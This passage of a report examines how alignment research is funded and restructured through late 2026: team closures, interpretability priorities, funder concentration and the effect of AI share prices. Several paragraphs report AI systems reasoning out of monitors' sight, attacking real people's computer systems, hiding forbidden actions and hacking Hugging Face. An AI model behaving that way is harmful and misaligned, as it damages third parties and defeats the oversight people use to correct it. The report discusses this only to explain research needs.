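On the last reading, OpenAI could give the team almost nothing until mid-2026 without breaking its promise. Even on the most generous reading, OpenAI had promised a shrinking share of its computing power, because it based the commitment on its chips as of July 2023. If its total computing power doubled every year, a fixed 20 units would fall from 20% of the total in the first year to 2.5% in the fourth.

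Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20%. Its computing power came out of the company's ordinary budget, which management reassessed every quarter, so a four-year plan would have depended on sixteen budgets. The team could ask for more between budgets, but management routinely refused. In December 2023 the team published one well-known experiment, in which a weaker AI model supervised the training of a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. One source said that the shortage of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

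Kahn gives no figure for what the team received, and OpenAI did not answer his questions. His sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their shares. At the time, departing employees had to sign an agreement under which OpenAI could take back their shares if they criticised it. (Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the company had never enforced this and was changing it.) But Leike made much the same complaint under his own name. He wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

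The sources disagreed about when the shortage of chips began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, as a board member, voted to dismiss Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work, which left the team without the only member who had enough influence to argue for its share of the chips. If they are right, a power struggle did much of the damage. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start, which would mean the company never gave the team the priority it had announced. Neither account involves a judgement that the research was failing.

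### The end of the team

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. The team had lasted ten and a half months of its planned four years.

OpenAI described the dissolution of its Superalignment team as a reorganisation, saying it was integrating the group more deeply into its other research to help meet its safety goals, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024). The company also said the change had begun weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Google and Meta had similarly spread their safety and responsibility staff across other teams. The companies argue that safety work is more useful when it happens throughout the company than when one separate team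 does it. Critics answer that without its own team, safety work has nobody to fight for its resources. But a separate team is not enough by itself, since the Superalignment team fought for resources and mostly lost.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also gave something like a scientific reason. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing, which Kahn took to mean more work on models under development and less on theories about future ones. This is a sensible way to do research but a weak argument against Superalignment, because the team had said in its founding announcement that researchers could study many of these problems on existing models, and the December experiment was an example.

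The case combines underfunding with redirection, like the American fusion law of 1980, which set a date for a demonstration power plant that Congress never paid for. OpenAI continued alignment research but no longer had a team with a deadline for solving the problem.

Many of the researchers left. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of AI as capable as humans, and that only about 16 were left by August. His figures are estimates, but Fortune named eight people who had left besides Sutskever and Leike. Some of the work moved with them. Leike went to lead alignment research at Anthropic, a rival company, but the team and its plan did not continue there.

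### Later closures at OpenAI

OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024. The team advised on whether the company and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most tasks. Its senior adviser, Miles Brundage, left because he believed his research would have more effect outside the company (NBC DFW's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns*). Rosie Campbell, another member, testified in court in May 2026 that staff could look for other jobs at OpenAI (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She had watched the company become less focused on research and more on products.

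In early 2026 OpenAI also disbanded its mission alignment team, about sixteen months after creating it, and moved the team's seven employees to other teams. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the team's job was to promote the company's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist".

These closures did less damage to alignment research than people imply when they list them with Superalignment as three safety teams lost in two years. One of the two later teams advised on policy and preparedness, and the other promoted a mission statement. OpenAI had announced no fixed term for either team. The closures still suggest that a team at OpenAI with a broad, long-term purpose should not expect to last very long.

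### Interpretability at Anthropic

Anthropic's interpretability team changed direction, and its researchers publicly explained why. Its main project had been to understand neural networks completely, by breaking a model into parts that a person can interpret and working out how those parts produce its behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on December 3 that the team had moved away from this project over the previous year. It now favours work that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

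One reason is that researchers have found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely. They are having more success translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic already uses tools based on this to monitor its models, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Another reason is that older ways of monitoring a model may be getting less effective. Developers can check a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, for signs of bad intentions, but this fails if the model reasons without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that reads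 the model's internal activity might still catch what the text leaves out.

The team has also spent more time investigating incidents. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. To find out why, investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and interpretability is the most direct way to examine that.

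Complete understanding is no longer the team's main goal, but the team still does basic science, studying how models think and generalise from their training at several levels of detail. Anthropic had set no end date for the original programme. The team had been publishing on it since 2021, so it was the main focus for about four years before the shift began.

This redirection differs greatly from OpenAI's because the researchers themselves argued for it, and there are no reports that management first cut the old programme's resources. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had come to a similar conclusion a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and seven colleagues, describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that stand directly in the way of making advanced AI go well, with experiments to measure progress. That team had already published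 disappointing results on practical tasks for sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a model's activity into meaningful parts. Because two rival teams were disappointed in the same way, the evidence of a scientific problem is stronger than if only one had been.

The two teams' agreement is not entirely independent, though, because both work for companies that release powerful models and have to deal with whatever those models do. Both would find it hard to tell colleagues with an urgent incident to wait for complete understanding. University researchers with no product to monitor might have seen the same results and kept pursuing it.

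The choice also depends on how soon very powerful AI arrives. If complete understanding needs another five years and AI transforms society in two, a team should switch to quicker work even if it is certain the long project would succeed. If AI takes ten years, switching could be a serious mistake, particularly because two leading teams have switched at about the same time. The long project may still continue elsewhere, but few outside groups have the same access to the most capable models.

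### The companies' shared fund

AI companies have also funded outside research. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set up a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists the four companies as backers, along with Jaan Tallinn and three foundations. The eight backers together contributed about a seventh of what Coefficient Giving alone has committed to Redwood Research over two years.

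The fund paid for research into making the most advanced models safe and for outside tests of what they can do. It began its first round of grants in April 2024. In June 2025 the Meridian Institute, which administered the fund, announced its own closure, and the Forum took over the fund's management.

The Frontier Model Forum named new grantees of its AI Safety Fund on December 11, 2025, a little over two years after the fund began. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* says that the remaining money will go to "narrowly-scoped" projects on urgent bottlenecks, a mild shift from supporting a field to solving particular problems. The Forum has not announced the end of the fund, but it set no fixed term at the start and has not promised to refill it. A researcher with a five-year idea would probably have to find funding elsewhere.

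Grantees do not seem to have lost their money when the fund lost its administrator. But the loss showed that all the donors who pooled their money had relied on one small organisation to get it to researchers, a risk that is easy to overlook. The takeover also left an industry body in direct charge of a fund that supports independent tests of its members' products.

### Why companies may still be good funders

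OpenAI argues that the leading AI companies are in a unique position to do alignment research that needs the newest models and a great deal of computing power. This is self-interested but largely true. Researchers need the model itself to read its internal activity, and companies seldom give outsiders that access to their best models. Testing a new training method at full scale takes more chips than most universities own.

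AI companies also need the results of alignment research, because they already have customers, who will not want an assistant that breaks into other people's computers or lies about what it has done. Fusion research had no customers who needed it soon, and Congress lost interest when oil became cheap. Anthropic's monitors and incident investigations show that alignment research can become part of running the business, and management is less likely to cut something it uses every day. A company's research team also does not need Congress to vote on its funding every year.

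Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in the late summer of 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that competition still pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. He thinks Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's, in which hundreds of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, partly through luck.

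Both arguments can be right, but about different kinds of research. A company gains directly from fixing a fault that its customers or security staff have noticed. It gains much less, at least for now, from solving a problem that will only appear in a system smarter than any human, and if it publishes the solution, its rivals benefit just as much. The Superalignment team worked on the second kind of problem and could not get chips. Anthropic's interpretability researchers have moved towards the first kind. These are only two cases, but they fit what economists found in American science, where researchers who lost federal money moved towards work that companies wanted.

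### The British fund and its company backers

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is meant to support research that companies are less likely to do. The institute launched it in July 2025 with £15 million and partners including Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the Canadian government's AI safety institute and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. Microsoft and OpenAI joined later, and the first round grew to over £27 million.

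OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million at early 2026 exchange rates), equivalent to roughly a fifth of the first round. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit, helps to administer the money. OpenAI said it wanted to support independent research and conceptual approaches that people can pursue outside the leading companies. Mathematical theory is a natural candidate for such support because it needs few chips and may not help any product for years.

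A pooled fund gives grantees some protection during a grant. A mathematician funded by the Alignment Project deals with the institute, so one company's change of strategy should not stop the work halfway through. The protection is weaker when the grant ends, because the next round needs the government and its partners to pay again. Several of those partners are AI companies or sell computing power to AI companies, so a bad year for the industry could affect all of those partners at once.

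As far as is known, the institute has not interrupted any first-round grants. "Cancellation" is too strong a word for its retreat from a 2026 round, since it had only said it expected to hold one. Still, a researcher who spent the spring preparing an application lost that time, and a university could not safely hire anyone in anticipation of a second round.

### Two institutes change their names

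Britain and the United States both announced government AI safety institutes in November 2023 and renamed them in 2025. The British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February of that year, which some people saw as a retreat from alignment and similar concerns. The change did not interrupt alignment research, at least, as the institute launched the Alignment Project five months later.

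The American change went further. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI was to work with companies on voluntary standards, test AI systems for national security risks, and resist foreign rules that the administration considered burdensome. The old institute had no fixed end date and lasted about nineteen months. It was redirected after a change of president, and much of its testing work continued under a new purpose.

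The direct loss to alignment research was probably small, because the American institute mainly worked on testing and guidelines and never had much money. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024, about as much as the Frontier Model Forum's fund had raised for several years of grants. The British institute began with £100 million from its predecessor, a government taskforce. That budget let it hire its own alignment researchers and attract company money to fund others, which the American institute never had the means to do.

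## Who pays for alignment research at the end of 2026

Charitable funding for AI safety more than tripled in a year. The thirteen funders in Manifund's bulletin of November 1, 2026 gave about $566 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Only part of this goes to alignment research, and the rest pays for things like policy work, training programmes and cybersecurity. Few funders publish a breakdown.

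| Funder | Where its money comes from | 2025 ($ million) | Expected 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors it advises | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors | No figure | 100 |
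| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | Coefficient Giving and others | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Jan Beckers, a German technology investor | No figure | 10 |
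| Manifund | Donors who use its website | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Donations (2025 figure is for its predecessor) | 1.2 | 4 |
| Total | | 566 | 1,852 |

### How concentrated the money is

Funder concentration is the degree to which a field's money comes from a few sources. One way to measure it is the effective number of funders. Take each funder's share of the total (*s*), square it, add up the squares, and divide one by the result:

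effective number = 1 ÷ (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²)

Four funders who each give a quarter of the money have an effective number of 1 ÷ (4 × 0.25²), which is 4. If one of them gives 85% and the others 5% each, the effective number is only about 1.4, because the field depends almost entirely on the largest. Manifund's figures give these results:

| | 2025 share | Squared | 2026 share | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
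| Coefficient Giving | 72.2% | 0.522 | 54.0% | 0.292 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0% | 0 | 13.5% | 0.018 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 10.6% | 0.011 | 10.8% | 0.012 |
| All others (squared separately, then added) | 17.2% | 0.008 | 21.7% | 0.008 |
| Sum | 100% | 0.541 | 100% | 0.330 |
| Effective number of funders | | 1.8 | | 3.0 |

The field therefore went from slightly fewer than two effective funders to three. Coefficient's share accounts for nearly all of this result. As long as Coefficient gives 54% of the money, the effective number cannot rise above about 3.4, however many small funders join.

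The effective number also doesn't reflect how much money there is. In 2025, funders other than Coefficient gave about $157 million, so the field would have lost most of its work if Coefficient had stopped funding it. In 2026 the other funders expected to give $852 million, more than the whole field received the year before. A sudden withdrawal by Coefficient would still severely harm the groups it funds, but the remaining funders could support many more of those groups than in 2025.

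### Problems with the figures

The largest problem is that Coefficient's $1 billion for 2026 covers all global catastrophic risks, including pandemics. By early November, its public databases listed about $287 million in 2026 grants from the two funds that Manifund counts. Manifund names roughly $240 million more that the databases leave out, including the grants to Resolution and Redwood Research, which brings the total to about $527 million. With that total instead of $1 billion, Coefficient's share would be 38% and the effective number of funders would be 4.7. Both figures are probably too optimistic, because they compare ten months of Coefficient's known grants with other funders' forecasts for the whole year.

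The 2025 result is more reliable. Coefficient says it committed $351 million that year to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. Using that figure instead of $409 million raises the effective number only from 1.8 to 2.0. So concentration very likely fell in 2026, but nobody can say precisely by how much.

Several of the other figures are estimates or targets. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million for AI safety in 2026 looks high, because the foundation had paid out nearly $200 million across all its programmes, including medical research, by late September. In June it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes protection against biological and cyber attacks and AI's effects on young people, but by November it had not published a list of recipients. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page it has since taken down,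 and Macroscopic's $100 million is a maximum for all the areas it funds.

Manifund also counts some money twice, for example when Coefficient gives to BlueDot and BlueDot then makes its own grants. Manifund thinks this makes little difference overall, which seems right, since the funders most likely to pass on someone else's money are small. Double counting makes funding look less concentrated than it is, but the calculation also has no 2025 figure for Astralis. Astralis had given more than $30 million in its first 18 months, so the field was probably a little less concentrated in 2025 than the calculation suggests.

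The table leaves out government spending and what companies spend on their own alignment teams, neither of which has a reliable total. Nvidia has promised computing power that it values at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. DARPA and the National Science Foundation are offering American universities awards of about $1.5 million each for work on interpretability, control and related subjects. Including this spending would make philanthropy look less important, but a researcher who wants to work independently of companies and governments still has to choose mainly from the thirteen funders in the table.

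### The same donors behind different funds

Moskovitz gives through more than one of these funds. He provided $29 million of SFF's main 2026 round and offered about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka announced in July. Coefficient also gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, about 36% of the $71 million BlueDot has raised. This suggests that about $4 million of BlueDot's 2026 grants came from Coefficient. If all of Coefficient's money counts as Moskovitz and Tuna's, the couple's total for 2026 is about $1,038 million, or 56% of the field's funding.

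Tallinn's money totals about $45 million across SFF and Lightcone Commons. Grouping the money by original donor lowers the effective number of funders from 3.0 to 2.8. Longview and Astralis pool or direct money from many people, so each should count as more than one donor. But even if none of those people gave a significant amount, the effective number would only return to about 3.0.

The couple's overall share hardly changes, but an applicant rejected by Coefficient has fewer independent alternatives than the table suggests. SFF, Lightcone Commons and BlueDot have different reviewers, which helps when Coefficient has doubts about the research but helps less if the donors are short of money.

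### Anthropic's listing

Many of these donors could run short of money at the same time because their wealth depends on AI companies. This correlation became much more important on November 18, 2026, when Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026).

Anthropic's seven cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. They hold about 240 million shares each, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. The pledge therefore covers 7 × 240 million × 0.8, or about 1.34 billion shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Its value has changed quickly:

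| Date | Share price | Value of the founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Before the listing, at the last private price | About $59 | $79 billion |
| November 18, listing price | $83 | $112 billion |
| November 19, first trade | $111.50 | $150 billion |
| November 23, close | $87.64 | $118 billion |
| December 3, close | $121.04 | $163 billion |

Between November 23 and December 3, the pledge's value rose by about $45 billion, 24 times what all thirteen funders expected to give to AI safety in 2026. The first value comes from Sataua's *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (2026), and the last price comes from MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026).

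The pledge does not bind the founders. Anthropic's filing calls such pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom. They also cannot sell most of their shares yet. The restrictions on selling last up to 365 days from the listing, although the founders can sell some shares after about 180 days.

Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion on November 23, into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns, and has announced no timetable for spending them. About half its employees take part in a programme in which Anthropic matches their donations, in some cases giving three shares for every one donated. Canelakes cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that the fund, the employees' pledges and the matching shares were together worth $156 billion at $95 a share. Four days later the same shares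 were worth about $144 billion.

Most Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Many will then probably use donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money to a charity. Even generous employees may therefore not fund any research before 2028.

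Nobody knows how much of the money will go to alignment research. Anthropic's early commitments include $50 million for nonprofits around San Francisco, $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million for a fellowship that helps nonprofits use AI. None of these is for alignment. Charities working on global health and animal welfare are also hoping for donations from Anthropic's employees. The founders started the company because they were concerned about AI safety, so some of their money will very likely go to the field, but any amount a group includes in its 2027 budget is a guess.

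### Other fortunes tied to AI

The OpenAI Foundation depends even more directly on one company. It owns about a quarter of OpenAI, and the value of that stake determines how much it can give in future. At the end of November, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, no higher than two months before and nearly 20% below its internal target for the fourth quarter, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The foundation can still pay for the grants it has approved, but slower growth could reduce its later giving.

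Moskovitz and Tuna's position is harder to judge because it is unclear how much of their wealth is still in shares of Meta, which is itself spending heavily on AI. They were also early investors in Anthropic. AsiaOne reports that a spokesperson told the *New York Times* they had moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. This deals with the conflict of interest, but the nonprofit will still have less to give away if the shares fall. Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic.

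If the money from Moskovitz and Tuna, Tallinn and the OpenAI Foundation all rose and fell together, it would behave like one source with 72% of the 2026 total. The effective number of funders would then be about 1.9, compared with 1.6 for 2025 on the same basis. This is the worst case, because Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI compete with one another and their valuations do not always move together. Still, a general fall in AI shares could erase much of the apparent improvement since 2025.

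### What a 50% fall would do

A fall of half is plausible, since Nvidia's shares lost more than half their value in 2018 and again in 2022. The effect on a research group would depend mainly on whether it had already spent money it expected but had not yet received.

A hypothetical group of 20 people costs $6 million a year. At the start of 2027 it has $3 million in the bank and a signed grant that will pay another $6 million during the year. An Anthropic employee has also said they intend to give the group 100,000 shares, worth $12 million at $120 each, when they are free to do so. In March, AI shares fall by half.

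The $3 million in the bank does not change. The signed grant is probably safe too, if the donor is rich enough to pay it from other assets, though the bankruptcy of FTX showed that donors can default on promised grants. The group therefore still has $9 million. Only the expected gift shrinks, to $6 million, and the employee may decide to postpone it or not give it at all. The table shows how long the group could operate from the start of 2027, first at its original size and then if it had doubled its staff in January because it was counting on the gift:

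| | Gift arrives at $120 a share | Gift arrives at $60 a share | No gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people, $6 million a year | 42 months | 30 months | 18 months |
| 40 people, $12 million a year | 21 months | 15 months | 9 months |

The group that did not expand has at least a year and a half to find another donor. The group that expanded may have nine months, and would need to warn its staff well before then. Hiring early does as much damage as losing the whole gift, because either one cuts the group's remaining time by at least half.

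Some organisations are already growing fast. BlueDot went from 6 to 20 people in six months and plans to have about 50 within another year. It has raised $71 million, so it is not relying only on future donations. But many of the people it trains and funds will need jobs at other organisations, and those jobs may depend on the next round of donations. American biomedical research had a similar problem when its budget stopped growing in 2003.

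### The share falls of autumn 2026

Technology shares fell sharply in November. By November 20, the Nasdaq Composite, a US index with many technology companies, had lost all its gains for the year (KSL, *Nasdaq wipes out gains for the year*). Five days later, the narrower Nasdaq 100 fell more than 4% in one day (The Irish Times, *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks*, 2026). On December 4, the Nasdaq Composite fell another 2.4% and Nvidia fell 7.8%.

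Anthropic's shares at first fell with the others. They dropped 8.5% on November 20 and went below the listing price on November 24, five days after trading began (Dina, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, 2026). A donor who had planned a gift around the first trade at $111.50 would have seen it lose more than a quarter of its value in under a week. The shares then rose by nearly 50% in six trading sessions. They didn't always follow the market, and on November 23 they fell slightly while the Nasdaq rose by about 6%. So donors with Anthropic shares are exposed to the company's own ups and downs as well as the market's, and a fall in Nvidia or a bad quarter at OpenAI won't necessarily make them poorer.

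There are no reports so far of a major AI safety funder cutting its grants because of these falls. This is only weak evidence that funding is safe, because funders had decided most of their 2026 grants before November, Manifund compiled its forecasts before the worst of the falls, and most Anthropic shareholders who plan to give could not have done so yet. A fall that lasted through 2027 would be a better test, since donors will be free to sell their shares then and many current grants will be ending.

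### Would the money run out at the wrong time?

*Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* raises the most worrying possibility, arguing that the field will probably need donations most if advanced AI goes badly, which is also when AI shares are likely to collapse. (EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and has long supported AI safety.) For instance, an AI system might cause a disaster, after which governments restrict AI companies and investors sell their shares. Researchers would urgently need to find out what went wrong just as their donors lost much of their wealth.

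The opposing view is that if AI shares crash, the cause is more likely to be that AI has proved less powerful or less profitable than investors expected. Dangerous systems would then probably arrive later, and researchers would have more time. On this view, it is useful for safety donors to own AI shares, a strategy investors call mission hedging. If AI advances faster than expected, the shares rise and donors have more money when the work is most urgent, and if it advances slowly, they lose money when they need it less.

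Which side is right depends on why the shares fall, and this autumn's falls do not fit either account very well. Investors were worried about OpenAI's revenue, Nvidia's late quarterly report and high borrowing costs, among other things. The muted response to OpenAI's latest model could be a sign of slower progress, but the other worries are little evidence of how capable AI is becoming. Meanwhile, Anthropic's newest model had become better at reasoning without writing its reasoning down, which makes the model harder to monitor. So shares can fall a long way while alignment research remains just as urgent.

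Mission hedging is also less reassuring for long research programmes than for the field as a whole. If AI slows down, a ten-year attempt to understand neural networks completely, or to develop a mathematical theory of alignment, becomes more worthwhile because there is time to finish it. But these projects most need steady money, and a crash in AI shares would make them harder to fund. A donor could prepare for a crash by keeping some money in safer investments, but would then have less if AI shares keep rising.

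The best reason not to worry too much is the amount of money involved. If every funder in Manifund's table gave half what it expected to give in 2026, the total would be $926 million, still 64% more than in 2025. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Half of that would be $20 billion, and 3% of that would exceed AI safety's entire 2025 funding.

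These totals make a return to the budgets of the early 2020s unlikely, but they do not guarantee any particular group's funding. Organisations that have expanded to use $1.85 billion a year could not all survive on $926 million. Berger's $40 billion forecast also covers every kind of charity. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", although he expects AI donors to act with more urgency. An alignment group should probably treat the new fortunes as a good chance of more money rather than as a replacement for its current donors.

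### Will donors with AI shares fund critics?

A donor might also have plenty of money but prefer not to fund people who could reduce the value of their shares. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. Her example is Redwood Research, one of two organisations that OpenAI brought in to investigate after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Redwood depends heavily on Coefficient, whose hopes for more donors rest partly on the success of Anthropic and OpenAI.

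An Anthropic employee who donates shares might sincerely believe that the best alignment research is the sort Anthropic does, and so fund methods for making the next model safer to release. Researchers who think this approach is failing, or who want companies to stop building more powerful models, would find it harder to get funding. Outsiders would struggle to detect this bias, because funders rarely explain why they rejected an application.

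Some AI investors have so far supported work that could hurt AI companies. Coefficient, which Moskovitz funds, pays for Redwood, whose work can embarrass AI companies. Tallinn's published priorities include speed limits, veto committees and off-switches for AI, any of which could make AI companies less valuable. But both men were rich before they invested in Anthropic. People whose wealth, careers and friends are all at one AI company are in a different position, and they have hardly begun to give.

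When Coefficient and Good Ventures invest in for-profit AI or biosecurity companies, by default they give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes mosquito nets. They announced this arrangement in October 2026 and expect the investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. It is meant to keep Coefficient's judgement independent, because Coefficient gains nothing financially if its policy grants help those companies. The charity takes on the risk that the shares may turn out to be worth very little.

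The policy covers these new investments, not the rest of Moskovitz and Tuna's wealth, and it doesn't bind other donors. Astralis goes further and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. It expected to give about $100 million in 2026, roughly 5% of the total in Manifund's table, so a group that accepted money only from funders with a rule this strict would have few funders to apply to.

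## Proposals for steadier funding

Some of the remedies that donors and grantees debated in 2025 and 2026 would give a research group more funders to turn to. Others would help it keep going after a funder leaves, or make donors less likely to run short of money at the same time. All of them have a drawback, usually that they use money that could have paid for research immediately.

### More large funders

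Jack Lewars, who runs the donor advisory firm Ultra Philanthropy, argued in 2026 that two funders the size of Coefficient Giving would be better than one twice as big. He considers a field's funding too concentrated if no one else could become a grantee's majority funder after its main funder left.

AI safety now has the equivalent of about three equal funders, but many groups would still fail this test. Redwood Research's grant from Coefficient is about $35 million a year, and replacing even half of that would take more than a quarter of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expected to give in 2026. A group that spends $3 million a year is easier to rescue. But SFF made 115 grants in its main 2026 round, averaging about $550,000 by Manifund's figures, and a new funder would have to give nearly three times that average to cover half of the group's budget.

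Grantees are also getting bigger. Coefficient Giving has made most of its grants of over $20 million for global catastrophic risks this year, and it often encourages groups to plan for more computing power and higher salaries. Larger budgets help the research, but they leave fewer funders able to replace Coefficient's support. Resolution is starting with Coefficient as its only funder and hopes to raise money from a mix of sources once it has results.

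Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient would think of an idea. He worries that the whole field will share a dominant funder's blind spots, and that one organisation cannot be good at judging both $100 million grants and $100,000 ones. He also doubts that a large funder can more than double its giving in a year, so new donors' money might have to wait to be spent. He cites Warren Buffett as a warning. In 2006 Buffett pledged most of his fortune to the Gates Foundation instead of starting a similar one. He has since left the foundation out of his will and, this year, out of his mid-year giving.

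Lewars advises donors for a living and manages a small fund, so he could gain if donors took his advice. He tells readers to discount his argument accordingly.

Lewars accepts several objections to creating new foundations. They would probably choose worse grants at first, and they would duplicate staff and paperwork. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, so new funders might hire them away from the old ones. Lewars answers that donors can expand existing medium-sized funders. In the discussion of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, an occasional SFF reviewer also doubted that the shortage had to hold up much money. SFF hires people for a month or two to move millions of dollars, and the reviewer could name five organisations able to use an extra $10 million.

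### The unilateralist's curse

A more serious objection is that extra funders make it easier for harmful projects to get money. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered a group of well-meaning people who each estimate a project's value imperfectly and can each go ahead with it alone. Whether it goes ahead depends on the highest estimate, which is usually too high. In alignment research, a harmful project might be a safety tool that mostly helps companies build more dangerous models.

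In their model, the estimates scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 1. If a project's true value is −1, each funder has a probability *p* of about 16% of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that at least one of *N* funders pays for it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The same model also gives the chance that every funder wrongly rejects a good project, with a value of +1:

| Independent funders | Harmful project gets money | Good project gets none |
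|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 29% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 50% | 0.06% |
| 14 | 91% | Almost 0% |

A second funder therefore nearly doubles the risk from a harmful project, but makes a good one far less likely to go without money. Whether this is a good trade depends on how common harmful projects are and how much damage they do. Going from two funders to four adds much more risk and hardly any further protection for good projects.

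Lewars replies that there is enough money for fewer than fifteen large funders, not hundreds. This weakens the objection less than he suggests, because in the model fourteen funders are already enough to fund most harmful projects. His better reply is that multiple funders can share information, whereas a lone funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake. Bostrom and colleagues also recommend sharing information, but warn that people often still disagree afterwards.

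Funders can protect themselves from the unilateralist's curse without talking to each other by supporting only projects that look clearly good. In one version of the model, four funders do best if each requires an estimate above 1 instead of above 0. The harmful project's chance of funding then falls from 50% to about 9%, while the good project still has a 94% chance. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* likewise argues that people who allow for the curse largely escape it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* notes that even the original paper conceded that history does not clearly favour conformity.

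In the model, funders make independent mistakes. If new foundations hire from the same small circle as Coefficient, they will make many of the same mistakes. That would weaken the curse but also remove much of the reason for having more foundations.

### Reserves

Suppose a group spends $3 million a year and loses a funder that supplies 70% of that. If it keeps spending at the same rate, it runs a deficit of $175,000 a month, which adds up to $1.575 million if finding a replacement takes nine months.

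| | 6 months' reserves ($1.5 million) | 18 months' reserves ($4.5 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Money left after the search | None ($75,000 short) | $2.9 million |
| Time until the money runs out | 8.6 months | 25.7 months |
| The same, keeping $750,000 for an orderly closure | 4.3 months | 21.4 months |
| Time until the money runs out if the other donors leave too | 6 months | 18 months |

The group with six months' reserves runs out of money about two weeks too early. It could close that gap by immediately cutting its spending by a little over 3%. But a responsible manager would keep some money back to give staff notice and pay the bills if the group closes. If the group set aside three months' costs for this, it would have to start closing after about four months, less than halfway through the search.

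The group with 18 months' reserves survives in every version, but its extra $3 million could have paid for a full year of research. Donors may also see a large bank balance as a sign that a group doesn't need their money.

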